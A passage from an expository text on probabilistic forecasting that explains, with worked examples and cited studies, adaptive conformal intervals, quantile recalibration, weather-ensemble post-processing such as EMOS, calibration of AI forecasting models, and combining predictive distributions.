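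For later months, the forecaster doesn't yet know the intervening errors, so replaces their squares with the predicted variances. The gap between the predicted and the long-run variance shrinks by 20% a month. After an error of +30, the gap would be 148 for the first month and about 13 for the twelfth. GARCH can therefore help most at short horizons. It assumes that the errors are normal once one allows for their changing variance, so it doesn't correct a skewed distribution.

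Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, responds to misses and needs no model of the variance. After each outcome it changes the miss rate α that the next interval aims for:

new α = old α + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where *miss* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 0.20 to 0.16, which makes the next interval wider. A hit raises it to 0.21. Four hits and a miss cancel out.

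This rule's guarantee doesn't require exchangeability. For any sequence of outcomes, the share of misses over *T* periods differs from the target by at most 17/*T* in this example. This bound is loose after 100 periods, at 17 percentage points, but falls to 1.7 points after 1,000.

The drawback is that the interval's width can change abruptly. In the shop's case, the first miss would raise the half-width from 16 to 22 units. After a third consecutive miss, the rule would raise the target coverage to 92%, which nine errors can't provide, so the interval would become infinite. A smaller γ makes the width steadier but slows the response to a break. Intervals can also have correct long-run coverage without being useful. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% by repeatedly issuing four infinite intervals and then an empty one.

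### Stretching one-month errors to a year

The intervals so far have been for forecasts one month ahead. Forecasters can collect separate errors for each horizon, but these errors cover overlapping periods and are few at long horizons. Chatfield warns that their estimated spread can even shrink as the horizon grows, and suggests smoothing the estimates.

Zaborowski and colleagues instead take the shape of the distribution from one-month errors and its growth over time from the forecasting model. They keep the median in place and stretch the distance of every other quantile from it:

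rescaled quantile = median + (quantile − median) × s_h / s.

Here *s_h* is the model's standard error at *h* months. If the errors are genuine forecast errors, *s* is the model's standard error at one month. If they are in-sample residuals, *s* is their standard deviation, so the rescaling corrects their size even at one month.

With a smoothing parameter of 0.5, Theta's standard error is 1.94 times as large at twelve months as at one. The shop's historical-simulation interval runs from 184 to 222, with a median of 204. If the point forecast twelve months ahead is also 200, multiplying the distances from the median by 1.94 widens the interval to 165 to 239. Rescaling preserves the skew, but it also carries over any error in the model's estimate of how uncertainty grows. ARIMA's standard errors, for instance, leave out the uncertainty in its estimated coefficients.

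### Residuals against forecast errors on 14,407 series

Zaborowski and colleagues tested four of these methods in August 2026: historical simulation, conformal prediction, quantile regression and GARCH. They took the monthly M4 series with at least 27 years of data, cut each to its last 324 months and dropped four series whose values had not changed for six years. The base forecasts came from Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. They forecast each of the last 12 months from 1 to 12 months ahead, which gave about 2.1 million forecasts per method. The benchmark was the normal distribution that each model's software supplies.

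They calibrated every method twice, once with the residuals of the current model and once with one-month forecast errors from a rolling-origin test that began after the first 72 months. The table gives the percentage reduction in CRPS, averaged over the twelve horizons.

| Method and errors used | Theta | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, residuals | 3.10 | 3.25 | 3.52 |
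| Historical simulation, forecast errors | 2.58 | 1.76 | 3.15 |
| Conformal prediction, residuals | 2.56 | 3.14 | 3.67 |
| Conformal prediction, forecast errors | 2.33 | 1.79 | 3.37 |
| Quantile regression, residuals | 4.59 | 0.52 | 4.53 |
| Quantile regression, forecast errors | 3.48 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| GARCH, residuals | 2.08 | 0.21 | 2.67 |
| GARCH, forecast errors | 1.15 | 0.02 | 1.78 |

All 24 variants improved on the benchmark, but by less than 5%. Some of the gain may come from better-centred forecasts, because historical simulation and quantile regression can also shift the median. The results don't include coverage, so they don't show whether 90% intervals contained 90% of outcomes after post-processing.

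A method can also improve forecasts on average while doing worse on many series. When Zaborowski and colleagues ranked the methods on each series, only two variants (historical simulation with residuals, and quantile regression with forecast errors) were significantly better than the benchmark for all three base models.

For exponential smoothing, the best method also changed with the horizon. GARCH with forecast errors ranked first at one month, quantile regression with forecast errors at three, conformal prediction with residuals at six, and historical simulation with residuals at nine and twelve. For Theta, quantile regression with residuals ranked first at every horizon. GARCH's relative performance generally declined as the horizon lengthened, and some of its variants ended up worse than the benchmark, as one would expect from a method whose information about current volatility fades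 within months.

Surprisingly, residuals did better than forecast errors in 11 of the 12 pairings, all except quantile regression on exponential smoothing, and their advantage usually grew with the horizon. Residuals are normally too small, but here rescaling corrected much of that, and the residuals were used only for the shape of the distribution.

The data also favoured residuals. A model with few parameters fitted to 312 months has residuals only slightly smaller than its forecast errors. There were also 72 more residuals than forecast errors, which Zaborowski and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the result. The earliest forecast errors came from models fitted to only six years of data, so they may be a poor guide to the errors of a model fitted to 26 years. For short series, or for flexible models such as large neural networks, forecast errors could easily work better than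 residuals.

A stronger argument for residuals is that rolling forecasts take roughly 200 times as much computing time. With ARIMA, they raised the time per series from 1.1 seconds to 3.3 minutes. At that rate, preparing all 14,407 series for one forecast date would take a single processor thread 33 days instead of four and a half hours. Post-processing with residuals took only a fifth of a millisecond per series for historical simulation and conformal prediction, and 0.12 seconds for quantile regression. A company that has stored its past forecasts has already done the slow computation, and can test both residuals and rolling forecast errors on its own data.

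### Distributions from tree models

Boosted trees produce point forecasts by default, so entrants who used them in M5's quantile contest needed a way to get distributions. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that they mostly trained the trees directly on the pinball loss or built distributions from past residuals. Training on the pinball loss is practical for a few quantiles, but less so for a whole distribution, which needs many.

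Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, can also produce a predictive distribution. Each tree sorts the training cases into small groups called leaves. For an ordinary forecast, the forest averages the outcomes in the leaves that a new case reaches. A quantile forest instead uses those outcomes as the predictive distribution. Amazon used a version of the quantile forest to forecast demand for new products. When data are missing, a case can stop in a much larger group of training cases before it reaches a leaf. Amazon's version therefore draws the same number of outcomes from every tree, so that the trees that sorted the case least don't dominate the distribution.

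Januschowski and colleagues also tested their Level Set Forecaster, which can be added to any trained point forecaster. It groups training cases that received nearly the same forecast and merges neighbouring groups until each has enough cases. For a new forecast, it uses the quantiles of the actual outcomes in the matching group as the predicted quantiles.

Taking quantiles from the outcomes of past cases with similar forecasts suits products that rarely sell. Suppose a group contains 1,000 past cases with a forecast near 0.4 units a day. The store sold nothing in 700 of them, one unit in 220, two in 60 and three in 20. The 0.9 quantile is then one unit and the 0.99 quantile is three. A symmetric interval around 0.4 would either miss the larger sales or include negative ones.

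Januschowski and colleagues applied the method to the winning point forecasts from the accuracy contest and compared the result with the top five entries in the quantile contest. The comparison covers only individual products in individual stores, the lowest level of M5. The figures are weighted quantile losses, and the last column is their average over nine quantiles.

| Forecast | 0.5 quantile | 0.975 quantile | 0.995 quantile | Average |
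|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy winner with Level Set Forecaster | 0.724 | 0.218 | 0.086 | 0.356 |
| Quantile contest, first | 0.699 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
| Second | 0.690 | 0.197 | 0.077 | 0.357 |
| Third | 0.747 | 0.193 | 0.074 | 0.354 |
| Fourth | 0.713 | 0.193 | 0.062 | 0.347 |
| Fifth | 0.766 | 0.204 | 0.068 | 0.361 |

The converted point forecasts had an average loss 6% above the winner's and would have ranked fourth of the six at this level. This is a good result for a method added afterwards without tuning, but the test was preliminary and run by the method's own developers. The contest ranked teams on all twelve levels, where errors shared between products matter much more.

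For comparison, DeepAR, a neural network that assumes a type of distribution in advance, had an average loss of 0.440 with its default, Student's *t* distribution, and 0.347 with the negative binomial, which is meant for counts. Using the wrong distribution raised DeepAR's loss by far more than the gap between first and fifth place.

The converted forecasts were weakest in the upper tail, where their loss was the highest of the six and, at the 0.995 quantile, 57% above the winner's. This is likely because the groups consist of training cases. A boosted model that has partly memorised an unusually busy day gives that day a high forecast, which puts it in a different group from a similar new day. The new day's group then contains too few large sales, so its upper quantiles are too low, and a store that used them to set its stock would run out too often.

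## Recalibrating a predictive distribution

A store whose upper quantiles are too low can correct them without changing its forecasting method. If sales exceeded the 0.9 quantile in 30% of past months, that quantile has behaved like a 0.7 quantile, and the store can relabel it as one. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) turned this idea into quantile recalibration, a procedure that works on the predictive distributions of any model.

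### Quantile recalibration on ten outcomes

The procedure has three steps:

1. For each past forecast, find the level at which the outcome fell. This is the probability that the forecast gave to that outcome or anything lower.
2. For each level *p*, calculate *R*(*p*), the share of past outcomes that fell at or below it.
3. In each new forecast, replace every cumulative probability *F*(*y*) with *R*(*F*(*y*)).

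Statisticians call the level in step 1 the probability integral transform, or PIT. With calibrated forecasts, the levels spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the shop's software issues a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4% of the point forecast. At a forecast of 200, the 80% interval is 190 to 210, as in the first example. The table adds June to the nine months already on record.

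| Month | Forecast | Standard deviation | Sales | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 150 | 6.0 | 154 | 0.75 |
| October | 140 | 5.6 | 132 | 0.08 |
| November | 200 | 8.0 | 210 | 0.89 |
| December | 260 | 10.4 | 244 | 0.06 |
| January | 160 | 6.4 | 148 | 0.03 |
| February | 240 | 9.6 | 262 | 0.989 |
| March | 170 | 6.8 | 168 | 0.38 |
| April | 210 | 8.4 | 224 | 0.95 |
| May | 190 | 7.6 | 196 | 0.79 |
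| June | 200 | 8.0 | 222 | 0.997 |

Three of the ten outcomes fell below the 0.1 level and three above the 0.9 level, so *R*(0.1) is 0.3 and *R*(0.9) is 0.7. The 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. For its new 0.9 quantile, the shop uses the level that nine of the ten outcomes did not exceed, which is February's 0.989. For its new 0.1 quantile, it uses January's level of 0.03.

If the July forecast is 250, with a standard deviation of 10, the 80% interval changes from 237–263 to 231–273. For a forecast of 150, it changes from 142–158 to 139–164. Unlike historical simulation, the correction therefore keeps the model's information about which months are more uncertain. It also moves the July median from 250 to 257, because only four of the ten outcomes fell below the old median. That is very weak evidence of bias, so the shift is probably noise.

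The new interval is also still a little too narrow. The ten old levels form 11 gaps, and eight of these lie between the new limits, so the expected coverage is 8/11, or 73%, by the same counting as for historical simulation. With 100 past outcomes, it would be 79%.

### Isotonic regression and Platt scaling

*R*(*p*) changes only at the observed levels, and the shop needs a smoother rule for the levels in between. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which fits the never-decreasing curve closest to the data. The observed shares already never decrease, so the curve passes through them.

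Platt scaling, a method from classification, uses a curve with two coefficients:

new level = σ(a × logit(p) + b),

where logit(*p*) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and σ is its inverse. A value of *a* below 1 pulls the labels towards the middle, which widens the intervals, and *b* shifts them up or down. Fitted only to the shop's shares at 0.1 and 0.9, the curve has *a* = 0.39 and *b* = 0. It relabels the software's 0.99 quantile as 0.85, and puts the new 0.9 quantile for July at 277 units instead of 273.

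The choice between isotonic regression and Platt scaling matters mainly in the tails. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two methods on forecasts from four foundation models. Before recalibration, coverage at four extreme levels (0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99) was off by 7.7 percentage points on average. Fitting the recalibration maps to levels that included these four reduced the error to 2.4 points with isotonic regression and 3.0 with Platt scaling. Fitting them only to levels from 0.1 to 0.9 gave errors of 8.0 points with isotonic regression, which stays flat outside the fitted range, and 3.5 with Platt scaling.

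Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated two models on each of eight standard datasets. The calibration error, which sums the squared gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell in 14 of the 16 cases and rose slightly in the other two. They fitted the recalibration map to the same data as the model and saw little overfitting, though they advise using separate data. Utpala and Rai (2020) found in *Quantile Regularization* that isotonic recalibration sometimes worsens miscalibration.

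Kuleshov and colleagues also forecast the daily sales of one grocery item in four stores. The original 90% intervals missed most outcomes, and the recalibrated ones contained about 90% of them. In a simulation of ordering perishable stock, using the recalibrated forecasts earned $61,690 per store, 1.3% more than using an average of five neural networks. The simulation didn't include the original forecasts, so the benefit of recalibration itself is unclear.

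### When better calibration improves the score

Kuleshov and colleagues reported calibration and point accuracy but no proper score for the recalibrated distributions, so their tests don't show whether the forecasts improved overall.

For one proper score the answer is known. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so higher is better. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, proved that recalibration with the true map raises the expected log score by

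gain = ∫ g(p) log g(p) dp,

where *g* is the density of the levels. The gain is zero if the levels are spread evenly and positive otherwise. For the shop, 40% of outcomes fell in the middle 80% of the distribution, so a coarse recalibration would multiply the density there by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. It would multiply the density outside by 0.6/0.2 = 3. The gain is 0.4 log 0.5 + 0.6 log 3 = 0.38, which is like multiplying the density at a typical outcome by 1.47. With only ten outcomes, this figure is too optimistic, because the shop fitted and measured the correction on the same months.

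No such result holds for the CRPS. Suppose a retailer issues equally many forecasts for two products, all normal with the correct mean. The first product's sales have a standard deviation of 10 units, as forecast. The second's have a standard deviation of 2, but the forecast standard deviation is 1. A single map fitted to both products widens the forecasts for both. Coverage averaged over the two products becomes exact at every level, and the average log score improves. But the CRPS rises from 5.64 to 5.87 for the first product and falls only from 1.22 to 1.15 for the second, so the average rises by 2.3%. The CRPS is measured in units sold, so the product with the larger errors has more influence on the average, whereas every outcome has equal weight when the map is fitted.

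### Influenza forecasts

Epidemic forecasts are good for testing recalibration on real data because public archives store many complete distributions. Rumack and colleagues recalibrated 27 influenza forecasters over nine American seasons, from 2010–11 to 2018–19, nationally and in ten regions. The forecasters predicted the percentage of outpatient visits with influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, as well as the season's onset, peak week and peak height.

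Cautious forecasters predict too little change from week to week, so outcomes fall at high levels of the predictive distribution while an epidemic grows and at low levels while it recedes. These errors partly cancel over a season, so a recalibration map fitted to whole seasons would miss the pattern. Rumack and colleagues therefore fitted each correction to forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same point in the calendar. They took a weighted average of a smooth curve through the observed shares, a two-coefficient curve from the beta distribution, and no correction, choosing the weights that maximised the log score on past forecasts. Including the uncorrected forecast limits the damage when the calibration sample is small, much like adding only part of an estimated bias.

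For the weekly forecasts, recalibration improved nearly every forecaster's log score and made the levels almost uniform for all but two very poor forecasters. The gain in log score closely matched the gain the formula predicts from the levels.

Recalibration improved forecasts of the seasonal targets for only about three-quarters of forecasters. Late in a season the peak has passed, so the forecasts are nearly certain and the outcome falls at a level close to 0.5 of the forecast distribution. This makes the forecasts look underconfident, and a correction fitted to those weeks wrongly sharpens forecasts made before anyone knows whether the peak has passed.

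The test left out one season at a time, so corrections for 2012 also learned from later years. In real use, an early season would have had a much smaller calibration sample. (Rumack and colleagues also recalibrated a combination of the 27 forecasters, which raises the separate question of whether to pool or recalibrate first.)

### Fitting a distribution to a weather ensemble

Weather services often start with an ensemble, which in meteorology means several dozen runs of one model from slightly different starting conditions. The spread of the runs shows how uncertain the weather is, but it is usually too small. Ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, which Tilmann Gneiting and three co-authors proposed in 2005, replaces the runs with a smooth distribution. For temperature this is a normal distribution with

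mean = a + b × ensemble mean

variance = c² + d² × ensemble variance.

Suppose *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1, *c*² = 3 and *d*² = 1. An ensemble with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C becomes a forecast of 21.5 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the runs differ more, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the corrected standard deviation is 3.5 °C. EMOS removes bias and adds missing uncertainty, while keeping the forecast wider on unpredictable days. If the spread of the runs contains no useful information, the fit can set *d* to zero.

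Forecasters choose the four EMOS coefficients that give the lowest CRPS on past forecasts. This optimizes a proper score directly, whereas quantile recalibration corrects how often, on average, outcomes fall below each predicted quantile. The weakness of EMOS is that forecasters must also choose the type of distribution. For wind speed, which can't be negative, a common choice is a normal distribution cut off at zero.

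Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, tested EMOS on wind forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the ensemble version of its AI model, AIFS. They used 9,246 weather stations worldwide, refitted the coefficients for each station from the previous 60 days, and scored forecasts for 79 days in autumn 2025.

Before correction with EMOS, both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a simple forecast made of each station's latest 50 observations, but afterwards both were significantly better than that forecast up to 11 days ahead. The AI ensemble's CRPS had been about 4% worse than the other ensemble's. EMOS removed most of this difference, and what remained was significant only up to day four and on day 15.

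Kocsis and Baran also tried quantile regression, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. EMOS had the lower CRPS for the first week, though the difference was significant only for the first three or four days. Quantile regression had better coverage and did better in the extreme tails at long horizons. It has many more coefficients, so Kocsis and Baran had to fit it to groups of similar stations, but they could fit EMOS to each station separately. Even EMOS was sometimes unstable when the 60 days included an exceptionally strong wind, so they had to penalise large coefficients.

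A single forecast has no spread, but forecasters can construct one from earlier forecasts for the same date. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) does this for Huawei's AI model Pangu-Weather, which issues one forecast at a time. The paper makes the standard deviation of the corrected distribution depend on how much the latest forecast differs from those made 12 and 24 hours earlier.

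### Neural networks and isotonic distributional regression

Rasp and Lerch extended EMOS in 2018 with a neural network that predicts the mean and spread of the distribution. The network can use many other inputs, such as forecasts of related weather variables and details of the location. According to Kocsis and Baran, such machine-learning methods usually outperform traditional ones, but they need a lot of training data, which was not available for the new AI ensemble. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) adds a penalty term to training to produce narrower distributions, and reports larger CRPS gains over the raw ensemble at shorter lead times. *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026) tests three types of network that can also make forecasts for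 places with no past observations, where a local EMOS fit is impossible.

Isotonic distributional regression assumes only that high outcomes are more likely when the forecast is higher, without specifying a type of distribution. For each threshold, it fits a curve for the probability that the outcome exceeds the threshold, and requires that the curve never falls as the forecast rises.

In the shop's ten months, sales never exceeded 250 when the forecast was 210 or lower. They did exceed 250 at a forecast of 240 but not at 260, which is the wrong order. The method pools those two months and gives both a 0.5 probability of exceeding 250. Repeating this for every threshold produces a full distribution for each forecast. The method has no settings to choose, and on the data used for the fit, no other set of distributions that respects the ordering has a lower CRPS.

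According to Trotta and colleagues, Bülte and colleagues (2025) applied isotonic distributional regression and a neural network to Pangu-Weather's single forecasts. For at least the first few days, both methods produced distributions about as accurate as ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble, or more accurate. The neural network had no significant advantage over the simpler isotonic regression.

In *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression*, Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the method's calibration in wind forecasts from an AI model. On new data, the levels of the outcomes within the forecast distributions cluster at simple fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. Pooling causes this, since a group of two months can only give probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1, and a group of three can only give thirds. Researchers probably overlooked the clustering because they usually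 sort the levels into 10 to 20 bins, which are wide enough to hide it.

Smoothing the distributions removed most of the clusters but caused other deviations from uniformity. Smoothing hardly changed the CRPS, which went from 0.4397 to 0.4395 for wind and from 4.159 to 4.165 in a simulation. A visible flaw in calibration can therefore have almost no effect on accuracy.

### Coverage of AI weather ensembles

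In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) show the same separation on a larger scale. They examined temperature and precipitation forecasts for 2022–2024 from two AI ensembles, GenCast and AIFS, and from NeuralGCM, which combines machine learning with a physical model. Most of the raw intervals covered too few outcomes. EMOS generally improved calibration. A conformal correction that adapts after each hit or miss made average coverage almost exact but left the CRPS almost unchanged.

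The wind forecasts probably gained much more because of the outcomes used. Kocsis and Baran compared forecasts for grid points with measurements at single stations, where local conditions create large errors that EMOS can learn to correct. Asch and colleagues mostly used the gridded weather data on which developers had trained the models, so there was less bias to remove. Their correction also moves both limits of an interval outwards or inwards by the same amount, so it can't correct bias in the centre of the interval.

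Asch and colleagues also found that coverage was lower on days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. Choosing days by their outcome selects cases where the unpredictable part was unusually large, so the lower coverage isn't necessarily a fault in the models. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues described at the start, even the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals would cover only about 60% of the highest 5% of outcomes.

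### Pooled, horizon-wise and conditional calibration

Coverage that is right on average can also hide errors a forecaster could have anticipated. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures this for 14 foundation models on 55 datasets from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. It uses three versions of calibration error, each averaged over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

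The pooled error counts the outcomes at all horizons together. If 90% of outcomes fall below the 0.8 quantile one day ahead and 70% do so two weeks ahead, the pooled share is 80% and the error is zero. The horizon-wise error is calculated at each horizon and then averaged, which gives 10 percentage points here. The conditional error also separates high from low values of the predicted quantile, so it detects a model whose 0.8 quantile is too low when it predicts heavy traffic and too high when it predicts light traffic. For any model, the conditional error is at least as large as the horizon-wise error, which is at least as large as the pooled error.

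On average, the horizon-wise error was 40% larger than the pooled error. The 80% intervals of Sundial, the worst-calibrated model, covered only 40% of outcomes.

The study then tested recalibration on the 42 datasets with at least 50 forecast windows. It fitted one isotonic map for each model and dataset to the earliest 20% of the windows, and measured the errors on the later ones. Eleven datasets had only one window per series, so for those it fitted the map to a random 20% of the series. The table shows the result for six of the models. Its first column gives the pooled error before recalibration on all 55 datasets, in percentage points.

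| Model | Pooled error before | Change in pooled error | Change in horizon-wise error | Change in conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | −12% | −1% | −2% |
| TiRex | 5.0 | −16% | −5% | −6% |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | −40% | −17% | −15% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | −51% | −29% | −26% |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | −62% | −39% | −32% |
| Sundial | 14.7 | −58% | −39% | −34% |
| All 14 models | 6.9 | −37% | −19% | −15% |

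A few badly calibrated models account for much of the average improvement. Recalibration lowered the horizon-wise error in 62% of the 588 pairs of model and dataset. In the other 38%, more than 200 pairs, the error stayed the same or rose. Even picking the best of four methods for each pair after seeing the results would have raised the share of improved pairs only to 63%.

Changes over time explain part of the shortfall. When the study drew the 20% of windows at random from the whole period, recalibration cut the pooled error by 67% instead of 37%, and 80% of pairs improved. A real forecaster can learn only from past windows, but the result suggests that many maps failed because the early windows were a poor guide to the later ones.

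The study reports no proper score after recalibration. Given the earlier example with two products, the lower calibration errors don't guarantee a lower CRPS.

### Why one map can't repair opposite errors

The rest of the shortfall would remain even with unlimited data, because a single map relabels quantiles the same way at every horizon. In the example, the 0.8 quantile has 90% coverage at one day and 70% at two weeks. Replacing it with a higher quantile raises coverage at both horizons, which improves the two-week forecast but makes the one-day forecast worse. A lower quantile does the reverse.

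*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* turns this into a theorem. Whatever the map,

horizon-wise error after recalibration ≥ ½ × (horizon-wise error − pooled error),

where both errors on the right are those of the original forecast. In the example, the limit is half of 10 − 0, or 5 percentage points. To see why, consider any higher quantile. The one-day coverage is still at least 10 points too high, so the average error over the two horizons is at least 5 points. With any lower quantile, the two-week coverage is still at least 10 points too low. The error reaches 5 points only if one horizon moves to the correct coverage while the other stays where it was. If both move equally, it stays at 10.

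If pooled coverage changes smoothly with the level, a single map can in principle remove the pooled error. But the study constructs cases in which any map that does so raises the conditional error by almost 50 points.

For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the pooled error of Moirai-Small was only 0.8 points, but its coverage was off by as much as 38 points at certain times of day. Recalibration raised the horizon-wise error on later windows from 10.5 to 11.7 points. For daily traffic data from the same source, Chronos-2 was simply overconfident, and an isotonic map raised the coverage of its 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

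One remedy is to fit a separate map for each horizon or time of day, as Rumack and colleagues did for different parts of the influenza season. But this divides the calibration sample, and with 48 hourly horizons each map would be fitted to few independent outcomes.

Errors that depend on the predicted value are just as persistent. When Moirai-Small predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. Recalibration reduced the extra error from this dependence only slightly, from 4.1 to 3.8 points. In *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (2021), Kuleshov and Deshpande address this problem by training a second model that takes features of the original distribution and predicts new quantiles, so the correction can differ from forecast to forecast.

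### Recalibrating for negative electricity prices

Some users care mainly about particular outcomes. Electricity prices fall below zero when generation exceeds demand, and a battery operator who can earn money by taking power at those times needs to know how low they might go. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, propose a correction for such cases. It has four steps:

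1. Divide the possible outcomes into ranges, such as negative prices and four ranges of non-negative prices.
2. For each range, take the part of every past forecast distribution that lies in the range and rescale it to a total probability of 1. Find the levels at which the outcomes in that range fell, and fit an isotonic map to them.
3. Adjust the total probability of each range, so that on average it matches how often outcomes fell there.
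4. Join the corrected pieces into one distribution.

Step 2 compares the outcomes only with the matching part of the forecast, so this method avoids the problem with coverage on extreme days. An ideal forecast would pass the test in every range.

Wessel and Allen applied the method to hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020. A neural network produced the base forecasts by predicting the four parameters of a flexible, skewed distribution. Each week they refitted the corrections to the previous 182 days. The CRPS in the table is in euros per megawatt-hour, and the calibration errors are sums of squared gaps, as in the tests by Kuleshov and colleagues.

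| Method | CRPS | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.0611 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.0636 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande's method | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.1290 |
| Separate maps by price range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.0051 |
| Separate maps, then quantile recalibration | 2.71 | 0.0010 | 0.0082 |

The original forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated overall but overstated the severity of negative prices. Quantile recalibration had almost nothing to correct on average and left that error in place, while separate maps reduced it by 92%. The separate maps improved the predicted frequency of negative prices less, moving it from about 6% too low to 5% too high.

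Every correction made the CRPS worse, by 0.8% for quantile recalibration, 1.9% for the separate maps and 4.9% for Kuleshov and Deshpande's method. Estimation error is a likely cause. Half a year contains 4,368 hourly prices, and at the 2020 rate of 3.4% only about 150 would be negative, many in neighbouring hours of the same windy or sunny day. A trader who cares equally about all hours would do better with the original forecasts, but the battery operator might well accept a 1.9% higher CRPS in exchange for a realistic range of negative prices.

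## Combining predictive distributions

There are two simple ways to average several forecasters' distributions for the same quantity, and the results differ in width. Suppose two weather models forecast tomorrow's minimum temperature at an airport. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 °C, one centred on 0 °C and the other on 2 °C.

The linear pool averages probabilities. With weights *w* that sum to one, its cumulative probability at each temperature *y* is

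F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + w₂F₂(y) + … .

The first model gives a 50% chance of frost and the second 2%, so with equal weights the pool gives 26%. Quantile averaging instead averages the temperatures that the models give for the same probability. Their 0.9 quantiles are 1.28 °C and 3.28 °C, so the combined 0.9 quantile is 2.28 °C. Averaging at every probability level gives a normal distribution with a mean of 1 °C, a standard deviation of 1 °C and a 16% chance of frost.

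The pool's variance is the average variance of the members plus the variance of their means. Here that is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of 1.41. The pool's 80% interval runs from −0.85 to 2.85, compared with −0.28 to 2.28 for the quantile average. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) reports that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance.

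The linear pool is the older method in economics. According to Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has in effect published an equally weighted linear pool since 1968. They rank the logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of the densities and rescales the result, as the second most common method. For the two weather models, the logarithmic pool gives the same distribution as quantile averaging.

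### When the extra width helps

If the temperature turns out to be 1 °C, midway between the two forecasts, the quantile average does better, with a CRPS of 0.23 against 0.36 for the pool. At 3 °C the pool does better, with 1.28 against 1.45. Which method is better over many such days depends on how far outcomes scatter around the midpoint. If outcomes are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the pool's expected CRPS is 5% higher than the quantile average's. With a standard deviation of 2 °C it is about 6% lower, and the two are equal at about 1.24 °C.

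The pool always improves on its members' average score. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that

CRPS of the pool = average CRPS of the members − disagreement,

where disagreement depends only on the forecasts. In the example it is 0.24, whatever the temperature turns out to be. The same identity holds for the Brier score and the ranked probability score, and for squared error it is the one that governs averages of point forecasts. It doesn't show that the pool beats other ways of combining the same forecasts.

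The average of two calibrated forecasts can be more accurate than either one, in which case it should have a narrower distribution. Suppose the temperature differs from its seasonal norm by A + B + C, where the three terms are independent and each has variance 0.5. One forecaster observes A and the other observes B. Each issues the correct distribution given what they know, which is a normal distribution centred on their own observation with variance 1. The midpoint of their forecasts misses the outcome by (A + B)/2 + C, which has variance 0.75.

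The table also shows what happens if the forecasters keep the same centres but understate their variance.

| Variance each forecaster states | Average variance of the pool | Variance of the quantile average | Actual error variance of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (correct) | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

When the forecasters are calibrated, quantile averaging and the pool both give distributions that are too wide, and the pool's is wider. Quantile averaging gives the right variance when the forecasters are mildly overconfident, while the pool does so when they state only half of their true variance. Adding forecasters widens the gap between the pool's variance and the actual error variance. With ten calibrated forecasters and the same error correlation of 0.5, the pool's average variance rises to 1.45, while the error variance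 of the midpoint falls to 0.55.

Evidence from real forecasters is mixed. For growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that the quantile average did better than the pool, both when the pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* found less support for the quantile average in 49 studies in which experts gave distributions for uncertain quantities. A test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of the quantile average in 28 studies, but rejected that of the equally weighted pool in only two, about as many as expected by chance. The quantile average was also the sharpest combination in those studies. The most likely explanation is that the experts were badly overconfident and that averaging their quantiles kept the intervals too narrow.

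### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

The first row of the table is an instance of a theorem. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probabilities for an event is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to whole distributions, with a short proof.

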